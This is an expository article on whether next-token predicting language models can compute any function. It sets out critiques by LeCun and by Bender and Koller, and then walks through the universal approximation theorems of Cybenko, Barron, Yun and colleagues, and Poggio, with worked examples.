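# Universal Approximation and Turing Completeness of Next-Token Predictors

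## Next-token prediction and what it means to compute a function

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text by having it predict what follows at every position, and the trained model answers a question by adding one word or fragment at a time. Some researchers infer from this simple training task that the model must be limited too, a kind of elaborate autocomplete, while others answer with theorems. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even very simple predictors can learn any efficiently computable function from examples that show the intermediate steps. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) argues that an existing,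 publicly available model can simulate any algorithm. Comparing these positions requires terms from both machine learning and the theory of computation.

### Training on the next token

Text is made up of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For simplicity, we count every word as one token here. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates a model's output with the opening of the sentence "So long and thanks for all the fish". Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the illustration assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". After "all" is added to the text, the model assigns a probability of 0.77 to "the".

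A forward pass is one run of the network, from input tokens to next-token probabilities. The input goes through the same fixed number of layers no matter how hard the next token is to predict. Each layer transforms its input by arithmetic with the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Training needs a score for each prediction. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. At 0.44 for "all" the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and at 0.77 for "the" it is about 0.26. Had the text continued with "that", at 0.08, the loss would have been about 2.53. For a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the losses add up:

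loss = −[ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where the bar means "given". The training procedure nudges the weights, over and over, in whatever direction lowers this sum across the training texts.

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a full sequence as the product of its next-token probabilities. For example, the model above gives "all the" a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, as the continuation of "So long and thanks for". *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that every distribution over sequences can therefore be reproduced exactly by a next-token predictor that gives the true conditional probability at every step. So producing text one token at a time does not in itself rule out any kind of text. But the argument assumes a predictor as sophisticated as the distribution requires, and does not show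 whether a network of a given size can be that predictor.

During training the model always predicts from the correct earlier tokens, so its own mistakes never enter its input. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose that after "So long and thanks for" the model puts most of its probability on "the", but the next word in the text is "all". The procedure records the loss for that position, and the input for the next prediction is still "So long and thanks for all".

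### Generating text and writing out steps

After training, there is no correct text to supply, so the model generates text autoregressively. The program around it picks a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most probable token, which makes the output deterministic. If random choice yields "the" where the original has "all", the next forward pass starts from "So long and thanks for the", which the model partly generated. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) calls this mismatch between training inputs and generated ones *exposure bias*.

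Generation stops when the model produces a special halt token or when the text fills the context window, the maximum number of tokens that one forward pass can take in. Some programs continue past that point by sliding the window forward, which drops the earliest tokens. With a five-token window, a model that has just added "all" to "So long and thanks for" would next receive "long and thanks for all", without "So".

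Question answering fits the same scheme, since a question is a text to continue. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, after which the most probable tokens should be "Charles" and then "Darwin". Developers usually train the model further on instructions with suitable responses to make it good at this. Some questions take a little more work, such as whether the number of words with more than three letters in "So long and thanks for all the fish" is odd or even. A model could answer after a single forward pass, or it could go through the sentence and write down after each word whether the count so far is odd or even: even, odd, odd, even, even, even, even, odd. The last entry is the answer, and each entry follows from the previous one and a single word of the sentence. Such intermediate tokens are called a chain of thought. They become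 part of the model's input in later forward passes, so it can use results it has already worked out.

A function assigns one output to every input. To define what it means for a next-token predictor to compute a function, Malach fixes an input length and a number T of generation steps, and assumes that the choice of token is deterministic. The predictor computes the function if, for every input of that length, the T-th token it generates is the right output. The earlier tokens can be anything. In the tally above, T is eight. Under a looser standard, the predictor approximates the function to within ε if, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, its final token is wrong with probability at most ε.

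### Turing machines

Theorists measure the computational power of next-token predictors against the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Turing (1936) described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* and modelled on a person who calculates by rule. The machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. It is always in one of finitely many states. A table of rules determines everything the machine does by giving, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next.

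Turing's first example machine prints 010101… without end. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* needs only two states. In one, the machine prints 0, moves right and changes state, and in the other it prints 1, moves right and changes back.

Answering the word-length question requires a machine that takes an input and stops with an answer. If we write a 1 for each word of more than three letters and a 0 for every other word, the sentence becomes 01010001. The machine below starts in the state "even" on the leftmost digit.

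| State | Scans 0 | Scans 1 | Scans blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | erase, move right, stay in even | erase, move right, go to odd | write 0, move right, halt |
| odd | erase, move right, stay in odd | erase, move right, go to even | write 1, move right, halt |

The digit for "long" sends the machine to "odd", the digit for "thanks" sends it back to "even", and the digit for "fish" sends it to "odd". It then reaches a blank square, writes 1 and halts, after nine steps. It computes parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. The same six rules work for a sentence of any length.

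Computing parity requires no memory beyond the machine's current state, but for other tasks the machine also uses the tape to store intermediate work. The encyclopedia's machine for adding two numbers represents a number n as a block of n + 1 ones, so 3 and 4 are written as blocks of four and five ones with a 0 between them. The machine erases the leftmost 1, replaces the 0 between the blocks with a 1, and erases one more 1. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7.

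The definition assumes that the tape never runs out and that a computation may take any finite number of steps. Because of these idealisations, whether a function is computable does not depend on how much memory any real machine has. Some functions therefore count as computable even though computing them would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

A Turing machine's table of rules is finite, so it can be written on a tape as a string of symbols. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which simulates any Turing machine whose rules are on its tape. Beside the rules, it keeps a record of the other machine's tape, head position and state. At each step it reads the current state and scanned symbol from the record, finds the matching rule, and copies out a new record with the changes that rule prescribes. This only requires finding, comparing, marking and copying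 symbols. Universal machines can be very small, and Lewandowski and colleagues build on one with 15 states and two symbols. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute everything a Turing machine can, on inputs of any length. The usual way to prove this is to show that the system can simulate a universal machine.

This property is considered important because of the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns what logicians call effective methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps if carried out without error, and can be followed by a person with pencil and paper without insight or ingenuity. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function for which there is such a method. It has no proof, because the idea of an effective method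 is informal. Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines* gives a broader version, that any realistic model of general computation is equivalent in power to Turing machines, and notes that a proof would first need a formal definition of "realistic". The evidence for the thesis is still good. Church, Gödel, Post, Markov and others proposed very different definitions of computability, and all of them turned out to pick out the same functions.

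The thesis is about calculation by rule, and according to the encyclopedia, writers on the philosophy of mind often misread it. It does not claim that reasoning or planning is such a calculation. Lewandowski and colleagues make this a condition of their claim that if a computer can perform a task such as reasoning, any universal Turing machine can too.

A computable function may still take too many steps to compute in practice. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps a machine takes on the worst input of each length grows with that length. The parity machine takes n + 1 steps on n digits. A machine runs in polynomial time if some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³, bounds its steps, and a function is efficiently computable if some Turing machine computes it in polynomial time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts two procedures on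 whole numbers. Euclid's algorithm, which finds whether two numbers share a factor, takes at most about 90 divisions when each number has 60 binary digits. Trial division looks for the factors of a single number by testing every smaller one, so the number of tests grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each added digit. A number with 60 binary digits requires more tests than the age of the universe in seconds. Treating polynomial time as efficient is a convention, and an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient even though it is useless in practice.

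### Circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, typically AND, OR and NOT, that each take 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. Its wires run only forward from the inputs to the output, and it has no tape or states. In a threshold circuit, each gate instead multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. A threshold gate with two inputs of weight 1 computes AND if its threshold is 2 and OR if its threshold is 1. A gate with one input of weight −1 and a threshold of 0 computes NOT, so threshold gates can replace all the Boolean ones.

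A single threshold gate cannot compute the parity, or XOR, of two digits. If a gate with weights a and b and threshold t could, t would have to be greater than 0, because the gate must output 0 when both inputs are 0. Both a and b would have to be at least t, because the gate must output 1 when exactly one input is 1. But then a + b would be at least 2t, which is more than t, so the gate would incorrectly output 1 when both inputs are 1. Two gates are enough. The first computes AND, and the second adds the two digits, subtracts twice the first gate's output and applies a threshold of 1. Seven such pairs in a row, 14 gates in all, compute the parity of eight digits, and other designs need far fewer gates.

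This circuit has eight input wires, so a nine-word sentence needs a larger circuit. Computing parity on inputs of every length takes an infinite family of circuits, one for each length, whereas the Turing machine does it with six rules.

One can turn a Turing machine into a circuit once the input length is fixed. Each layer of gates represents the whole tape, the head position and the state after one more step. A small group of gates can compute the new contents of each square, because they depend only on that square and its neighbours before the step. The number of gates is polynomial in the machine's running time, a standard fact on which Malach's proof relies. The converse fails because the circuits in a family need not all be generated by one rule. An example is the function that outputs 1 on every input of length n if the n-th Turing machine in some list eventually halts, and 0 otherwise.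 For each length, a circuit with a constant output computes this function, but no Turing machine can compute the right constant for every n.

A forward pass resembles a circuit because it has a fixed number of layers and a limit on input length. Autoregressive generation applies the same network repeatedly to a growing text, which is closer to how a Turing machine works.

### Expressivity, learnability and reliability

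The claim that a next-token predictor "can compute" parity is ambiguous, and much of the argument about language models depends on which meaning people intend. Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that participants in the debate conflate what a predictor could represent, what training teaches it, and what goes wrong when it generates text.

Expressivity concerns what some setting of the weights could compute, whether or not any training procedure would find that setting. One can therefore prove expressivity by writing the weights down, as with the 14 gates above. Malach's definition of computing a function fixes the input length, so it allows a different predictor for each length. A proof that uses this definition does not by itself establish Turing completeness, which requires a single system for all lengths.

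Learnability concerns whether a practical training procedure can find those weights from a feasible amount of data. Malach's formal definition starts with a tolerable error ε and a tolerable chance of failure δ. A class of predictors is learnable if some algorithm, given a number of examples that depends only on ε and δ, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a predictor that makes a mistake anywhere in the sequence on at most a fraction ε of new examples. This must hold for every source of examples that some member of the class fits perfectly. If the algorithm also runs in polynomial time, the class is efficiently learnable. What can be learned depends a good deal on whether the training text shows the tally after every word or only the answer "odd".

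Reliability concerns how often the trained model reaches the right answer when it runs on its own output, and for what input lengths. It needs separate treatment because one mistake can make the final answer wrong even if every later step is correct. In the tally, if the model writes "even" after the word "and", where "odd" is correct, and then updates the tally correctly for the remaining five words, it ends on "even", which is wrong.

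If a trained model reliably computes a function, then suitable weights exist, at least for the inputs on which it succeeds. But a proof that suitable weights exist does not establish that training can find them or that the trained model will be reliable. Bachmann and Nagarajan give a practical reason to distinguish learnability from reliability. If training has produced an accurate next-token predictor that occasionally makes mistakes while generating, an outer program may be able to detect a mistake, backtrack and try again. No such program can recover the answer from a model that never learned to predict accurately.

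## The case that next-token prediction sets a low ceiling

Sceptics about language models rarely deny that the models are useful, but they hold that predicting text one token at a time limits what the models can do, and that larger networks and more data will not raise the limit. The best known of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that the industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models will reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but by other means.

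In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called autoregressive language models "doomed" and gave several reasons. The models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. Any token can make an answer incorrect, so long answers tend to be wrong. Most human and animal knowledge is non-verbal, so a system that learns from text can't acquire it. The models also capture little of the reality that the text describes.

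LeCun has since changed parts of this case. In 2024 he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things that autoregressive models are not good for. In the slides for his Brown lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he assumes that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asks why it still cannot clear a dinner table. He was speaking of AI in general there, but he clearly now counts mathematics among its abilities. The slides also omit the word "doomed", though the omission is not a retraction. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast recorded a few months earlier, he said that adding synthetic data, further training and reinforcement learning to language models would never lead to superintelligence.

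His reasons amount to four separate claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

| Claim | Premise | Conclusion | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed computation | The network does the same amount of work for every token | It cannot solve problems that need more work | Impossibility |
| Missing information | Training rewards only the matching of written text | The model cannot learn what text leaves out | Impossibility, provided that the text really leaves it out |
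| Accumulating errors | The model builds on its own output, and any token may be wrong | Long answers are almost never right | What happens in practice |
| No grasp of meaning | The training data contain words but not what the words are about | The model cannot learn what words mean | Impossibility |

A single proof that something is possible refutes the claim that it is impossible, but claims about what models do in practice require measurements on trained models. Mathematical results about computation are most relevant to the claim about fixed computation.

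### Fixed computation and planning

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists swaps of the cups. A model that has to name the right cup with its next token uses the same number of layers whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand. If the swaps have to be followed one after another, some list will be too long for the model. LeCun concludes in his 2024 slides that the models have "weak representational power".

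The premise concerns the network more than the training objective. Developers could use the same loss to train a network that runs longer before difficult tokens. The conclusion is about expressivity, so describing weights that work would refute it. If the model can write a chain of thought that records the ball's position after every swap, instead of having to answer at once, its total computation is no longer fixed, and a limit on single forward passes would not by itself limit the model.

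LeCun's argument about planning starts from the same premise. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), he argues that passing an input forward through a network is not enough for reasoning or planning, which require searching for the output that best meets some objective. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that solving a new problem takes one component that proposes solutions and another that checks them. A "pure" language model does no such search, because it produces one token after another and never compares alternatives.

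His example of a search problem is finding the shortest round trip through a group of cities. There are 181,440 possible round trips through ten cities and about 60 quadrillion through twenty. A model that names the cities in order, with one token for each, runs ten forward passes for ten cities and twenty for twenty. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest trip with any kind of computer, so failing at this would not count against language models in particular. Supporting the critique requires problems that a search program can solve in reasonable time and a language model cannot.

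Planning also requires predicting the results of one's actions. LeCun wants machines to have a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. For example, someone planning a trip from an office in New York to Paris first works out that they have to get to the airport, then that they need a taxi to get there, and then that they have to go down to the street to find one. At each level, the planner imagines actions and keeps those whose predicted results bring the goal closer. According to LeCun, agents based on language models go straight from a situation to an action and cannot predict its effect.

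LeCun grants that some systems have a language model write many candidate answers and a separate network pick the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search and says that such systems are no longer pure language models. If anything that searches stops counting as a language model, the claim risks becoming true by definition. It is harder to classify a single model that writes a candidate, checks it in the tokens that follow and then tries another, because it searches while still producing every token by next-token prediction.

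Others base the planning critique on tests. Lewandowski and colleagues cite Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) for the view that language models cannot plan, alongside similar claims about logic, mathematics and correcting their own errors without outside feedback. They note that the evidence for such claims is often a demonstration of systems failing at trivial tasks. Such failures are good evidence about the tested models and prompts, but they do not establish that no next-token predictor can plan. A defender of the tested models would have to show them solving planning problems absent from their training data.

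### What text does not show

A seventeen-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and LeCun often asks why no AI system can do the same. Part of his answer is that people learn from the senses. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from its training text. In his 2025 slides he assumed ten times less data per nerve fibre and several times more training text, so the child's total is only slightly larger, at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes against 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model. The comparison therefore gives his argument much less support than it did, and data volume was never a very good measure, since much of what we see from one second to the next is the same.

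The better argument is that next-token prediction suits text but not data such as video. A next-token predictor can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. According to LeCun, nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video, and cutting the frames into token-like pieces does not work well. He proposes that systems instead learn an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, and make predictions in that representation. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he calls language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or the output of industrial sensors.

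In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller make a similar point with an example that doesn't involve the senses. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model sees only the code, never a compiler or a program's inputs and outputs. It must then run a program and give the result. Bender and Koller admit that the test is ridiculous, and say that this is the point, because the training data lack the information the model would need.

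No theorem could overturn the core of this argument. Suppose there were two versions of Java, one in which 7 divided by 2 gives 3 and one in which it gives 4, and programmers wrote exactly the same code in both. No amount of that code would reveal which version was in use. But a single comment mentioning a result would reveal it, and real code contains many such hints. Bender and Koller report the objection that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that state what output another program should give for some input. They accept that a model could perhaps learn the meaning of Java from these, but they count unit tests as partial grounding, a link to something beyond the form of the code, and think a developer would have to equip the model to recognise them.

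So the dispute is mostly about how much the text leaves out, which is an empirical question. A sceptic has to name something that text does not show, and the claim is false if a model trained only on text then learns to do it reliably.

LeCun also makes a more practical complaint about the further training that turns a predictor into an assistant. Experts write answers to common questions, but the number of possible questions is unlimited, and covering more of them becomes extremely expensive. A system that seemed very smart can then fail on a basic point because nobody trained it on that version of the question. This is a claim about how well models generalise, which researchers can test by giving them questions unlike those in their training data.

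### Accumulating errors

LeCun describes all possible token sequences as a tree, in which the correct answers form a small subtree. Each generated token has some chance of leaving that subtree. If that chance is the same for every token and the model cannot return to the subtree, the probability that an answer is correct falls exponentially with its length. Teacher forcing makes this concern more plausible because it doesn't train the model on its own mistakes.

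The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on assumptions about how errors occur. LeCun's 2024 slides give the formula without conditions, while his 2025 slides add that it assumes independent errors. He may not have changed his mind, since Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls a 2024 interview in which LeCun already called independence a strong assumption. The 2026 slides do not include the formula.

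LeCun also wrote that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. The formula supports that conclusion only if trained models make errors at a steady rate and fail to recover from them. Measurements would refute the claim if they showed that accuracy falls much more slowly with answer length than the formula predicts, or that models often detect and correct their mistakes.

### Form and meaning

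Bender and Koller argue mainly against the idea that language models understand language. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file, and *meaning* as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to recover that intent. The intent of "Open the window!", for instance, involves an actual window. Training on text supplies expressions without intents, so they conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn the relation between the two, however much text it gets.

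They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

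As long as A only wants to chat about her day, the octopus may pass for B. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies with something B used to say in response to similarly worded messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!". A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Answering requires knowing what the words refer to, and Bender and Koller say the octopus fails.

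Bender and Koller exempt models whose training data link words to something else, such as captioned photographs or texts labelled with how their meanings are related. Their argument therefore applies to models trained only to predict the next token of plain text, and to models with further training only if that training adds no such link. They also accept that a language model learns a useful "reflection" of meaning, such as which words are similar.

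*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the costs and harms of large language models, but it also builds on this argument. It calls a language model "a stochastic parrot", a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. On this account, people find the output coherent because they are used to language that comes from someone with something to say, so they read intent into it. Bender and Koller's argument, if right, implies that the model lacks access to meaning. The description also makes a claim about mechanism, that the model works by stitching together sequences it has seen, and one would have to study trained models to check it.

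As evidence, both papers cite models that did well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues. Bender and Koller describe one case in which the language model BERT scored well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions to make the cues useless. This is a good reason to distrust high scores, although BERT dates from 2018 and the result does not show how later models behave.

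Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they immediately suggest another reading, that accurate translation does not require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted this way, it is hard to see what result would settle the matter.

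Their prediction that the octopus would fail a sufficiently sensitive test is easier to refute, because a text-only model that kept passing such tests would disprove it. Some philosophers would deny that even such a model understands language. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules from books, and argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese, however good the answers are. On this view, a proof that next-token predictors can compute any function would not show that they understand anything, because those functions relate strings of symbols only to other strings, never to coconuts or bears.

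## Universal approximation: networks that can match any continuous function

The mathematical case against a low limit on what next-token predictors can compute began with a dispute about much simpler networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons, networks with no layer between input and output, can represent only a narrow class of functions. No single threshold gate can compute XOR, for example. Networks with a middle layer did much better in the 1980s, and in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) asked whether this success reflected a general ability or the results were "merely flukes". They proved that one middle layer is enough to approximate practically any function. Cybenko (1989) independently proved much the same result in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*.

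### The theorem and its conditions

The networks in question take a list x of d numbers. Each unit in the middle layer, usually called the hidden layer, multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function σ to the total. The output is a weighted sum of the n hidden units:

G(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + c₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + cₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Cybenko allows σ to be any continuous function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞, like a threshold gate with its step smoothed out. He restricts each of the network's d inputs to between 0 and 1, so x ranges over a d-dimensional cube. He proves that for every continuous function f on the cube and every error ε > 0, some number of units n and some choice of weights give |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube.

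The theorem fixes the function and the allowed error before choosing the network, so a different function needs different weights, and a smaller error may need more units. The theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

Cybenko's proof also shows that a suitable network exists without giving the network's weights. He argues by contradiction, supposing that there is a continuous function that such sums cannot approximate to arbitrary accuracy. It would then be possible to assign positive and negative weights to parts of the cube so that every possible hidden unit averages to zero, which he shows cannot happen.

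The restriction to continuous functions matters because a continuous network cannot match a sudden jump, and sorting inputs into categories involves such jumps. For that case, Cybenko proves the slightly weaker result that a network can come within ε of the right category number everywhere except on a part of the cube with volume at most ε.

Hornik and colleagues allow σ to have jumps, so their version covers threshold gates, and they replace the cube with any closed and bounded region. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) then proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, under very mild conditions on σ, the theorem holds if and only if σ is not a polynomial. This result covers the common activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged, because ReLU is not a polynomial. Cybenko's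 theorem does not cover ReLU because the function grows without limit.

Polynomial activation functions fail because adding hidden units doesn't raise the degree of the network's output. If σ(t) = t², for example, every hidden unit computes a quadratic function of its inputs, and a sum of quadratics is still quadratic. A smooth σ that is not a polynomial avoids this limit. Suppose the network has one input x and two units with the same constant b, one with weight h and one with weight 0. When h is small, the difference between their outputs divided by h is close to x times a fixed number. Similar combinations approximate x², x³ and every higher power, so the network can approximate any polynomial. Leshno and colleagues then use Weierstrass's theorem that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval.

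The added constants matter too, because without them a network G with σ(t) = sin t would satisfy G(−x) = −G(x), so it could not approximate cos x.

### Approximating x² with straight lines

With one input, we can write down the network ourselves. For example, to approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1, we cut the interval into n equal pieces and replace the curve on each piece with the straight line between its endpoints. On a piece from a to b, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals (b − a)²/4, or 1/(4n²) since each piece has width 1/n. The error is therefore at most 0.0025 with ten pieces and 0.000025 with a hundred.

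A ReLU unit computes ReLU(x − a), which is flat up to a and then rises with slope 1. Adding a multiple of it to a function therefore bends the graph at a and changes nothing to the left. The slopes of our ten lines are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9, so the graph starts with slope 0.1 and gains 0.2 at each bend:

G(x) = 0.1 ReLU(x) + 0.2 [ReLU(x − 0.1) + ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + ReLU(x − 0.9)]

This network has ten hidden units. At x = 0.25 only three of them are active, and the output is 0.025 + 0.2 × (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.065. The true value is 0.0625, so the error is the 0.0025 we calculated.

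The same construction works for any continuous function on the interval. If the interval is cut into small enough pieces, the function varies by less than ε within each one. On each piece, the line stays between the function's lowest and highest values, so it is always within ε of the function. The network needs about one unit per piece, plus a constant for the starting value.

The example also shows why the theorem requires a bounded region. Beyond x = 1, the network continues with slope 1.9. At x = 2 it outputs 2.9 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it outputs 18.1 instead of 100. More units could keep the fit close over a larger region, but the output of any network of this kind eventually becomes a straight line, so it can't match x² everywhere.

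### The cost of many inputs

With two inputs, ten divisions along each axis make a grid of 100 cells. With twenty inputs there are 10²⁰ cells, and with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image, there are 10⁷⁸⁴. A continuous function can behave differently in every cell, so a network that approximates an arbitrary one needs roughly as many adjustable numbers as there are cells. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", and wrote that his paper dealt only with whether an approximation exists.

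One way out is to ask for less than every continuous function. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considers functions that do not oscillate too much. He writes a function f as a sum of waves, multiplies the size of each wave by its frequency and adds up the results, which gives a number C_f. For inputs within a distance r of the origin, some network with n hidden units then has a mean squared error of at most

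(2rC_f)² / n

With r = 1 and C_f = 5, for instance, the bound is 100/n, so 10,000 units are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, regardless of how many inputs the function has.

This is because, as Barron shows, such a function is an average over a huge collection of possible hidden units. A random sample of n units from the right distribution approximates that average with a squared error proportional to 1/n. Opinion polls work in a similar way, which is why a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

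Barron also compares networks with methods that fix their building blocks in advance, such as polynomial terms, and adjust only how much of each to use. For the same class of functions, any such method with n terms and d inputs has a worst-case squared error of at least order (1/n)^(2/d). With 100 inputs, halving that quantity takes about 10¹⁵ times as many terms, whereas doubling the number of hidden units halves Barron's bound for networks. This advantage over polynomials does not follow from the universal approximation theorem alone.

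The bound can still depend on the number of inputs, d, through C_f, which grows exponentially with d for some functions. Barron gives many examples in which C_f grows only moderately, and argues that functions in science and engineering are often built from such examples. He also concedes that he has avoided exponential growth in the network size needed for a given accuracy, but not in the computation needed to find the weights, because he knew of no algorithm that provably finds good weights in polynomial time.

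### Transformers

The networks inside language models are transformers, which take a sequence of vectors, one for each token. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which mix information from other tokens into each token's vector, and feed-forward layers, which transform each vector separately. It was not obvious that the old theorem would carry over, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position and an attention layer compares tokens only in pairs.

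Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that transformers can approximate any continuous function from one sequence of vectors to another of the same fixed length, with inputs from a closed and bounded region. For every ε > 0, some transformer has an average error of at most ε over that region. Its layers can be very narrow, with four hidden units in each feed-forward layer, so all the extra capacity comes from adding layers. The transformer also needs positional encodings, which are numbers added to each vector to mark its place. Without them, reordering the input would only reorder the output, so each word would get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

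The proof builds a kind of lookup table. Feed-forward layers first round each input down to the nearest point on a grid with spacing δ. Attention layers then give every token a value that identifies both the token and the whole sequence around it. For example, the word "I" gets different values in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". (A small fraction of grid points are exceptions, which is one reason the theorem bounds the average error.) The remaining feed-forward layers replace each value with the desired output.

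For k tokens of d numbers each, the construction needs on the order of k(1/δ)^(dk) layers. With δ = 0.1, ten tokens of one number each would need about 100 billion layers. The model Yun and colleagues used in their experiments has 12. They show that an exponential number of parameters is unavoidable in the worst case, so a cleverer construction would not help much. They also doubt that transformers of practical depth can give every token in every context its own value, as the proof requires.

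The theorem also bounds only the average error, so the network may be far off on a small part of the region. The proof leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers use. It also lets every token use information from all the others, whereas in a language model each token can use information only from itself and earlier ones.

### Functions that break down into simple steps

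Approximating arbitrary functions unavoidably requires networks of exponential size, but the functions people want to compute are not arbitrary. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, a short note by Poggio (2025) that lists GPT-5 as co-author, explains that a deep network of polynomial size can approximate any efficiently computable function.

The argument starts from the standard conversion of a polynomial-time Turing machine into a circuit of polynomial size. Each gate needs at most three inputs, and Poggio calls functions with such a breakdown *compositionally sparse*. Next, one replaces every gate with a few neural units. Two ReLU units are enough for XOR, for example:

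XOR(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

The formula gives 0 when both digits are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. These values are exact, so no error builds up from one gate to the next. Computing the parity of 100 digits takes 99 XORs in a row, or 198 units. A table listing every possible input would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰.

For functions of real numbers, the construction works at a chosen precision. With inputs and outputs in binary, the network's size grows polynomially with the number of digits, and each additional output digit halves the permitted error.

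These networks are deep, and depth can greatly reduce the number of units needed. Poggio cites work by Matus Telgarsky on functions with many oscillations. A simple example is built from the tent function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy gives two tents, a third copy gives four, and ten copies give a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces from 20 units. A ReLU network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same zigzag, because each unit adds at most one bend.

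This is consistent with the exponential network size that Yun and colleagues found, because most functions cannot be computed efficiently. There are 2^(2^100) yes-or-no functions of 100 binary digits, far more than there are circuits of manageable size.

The core of Poggio's argument is a textbook simulation, so there is little reason to doubt it. He also suggests that this structure makes networks easier to train and better at generalising, which goes well beyond what the construction proves.

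### How much universality is worth

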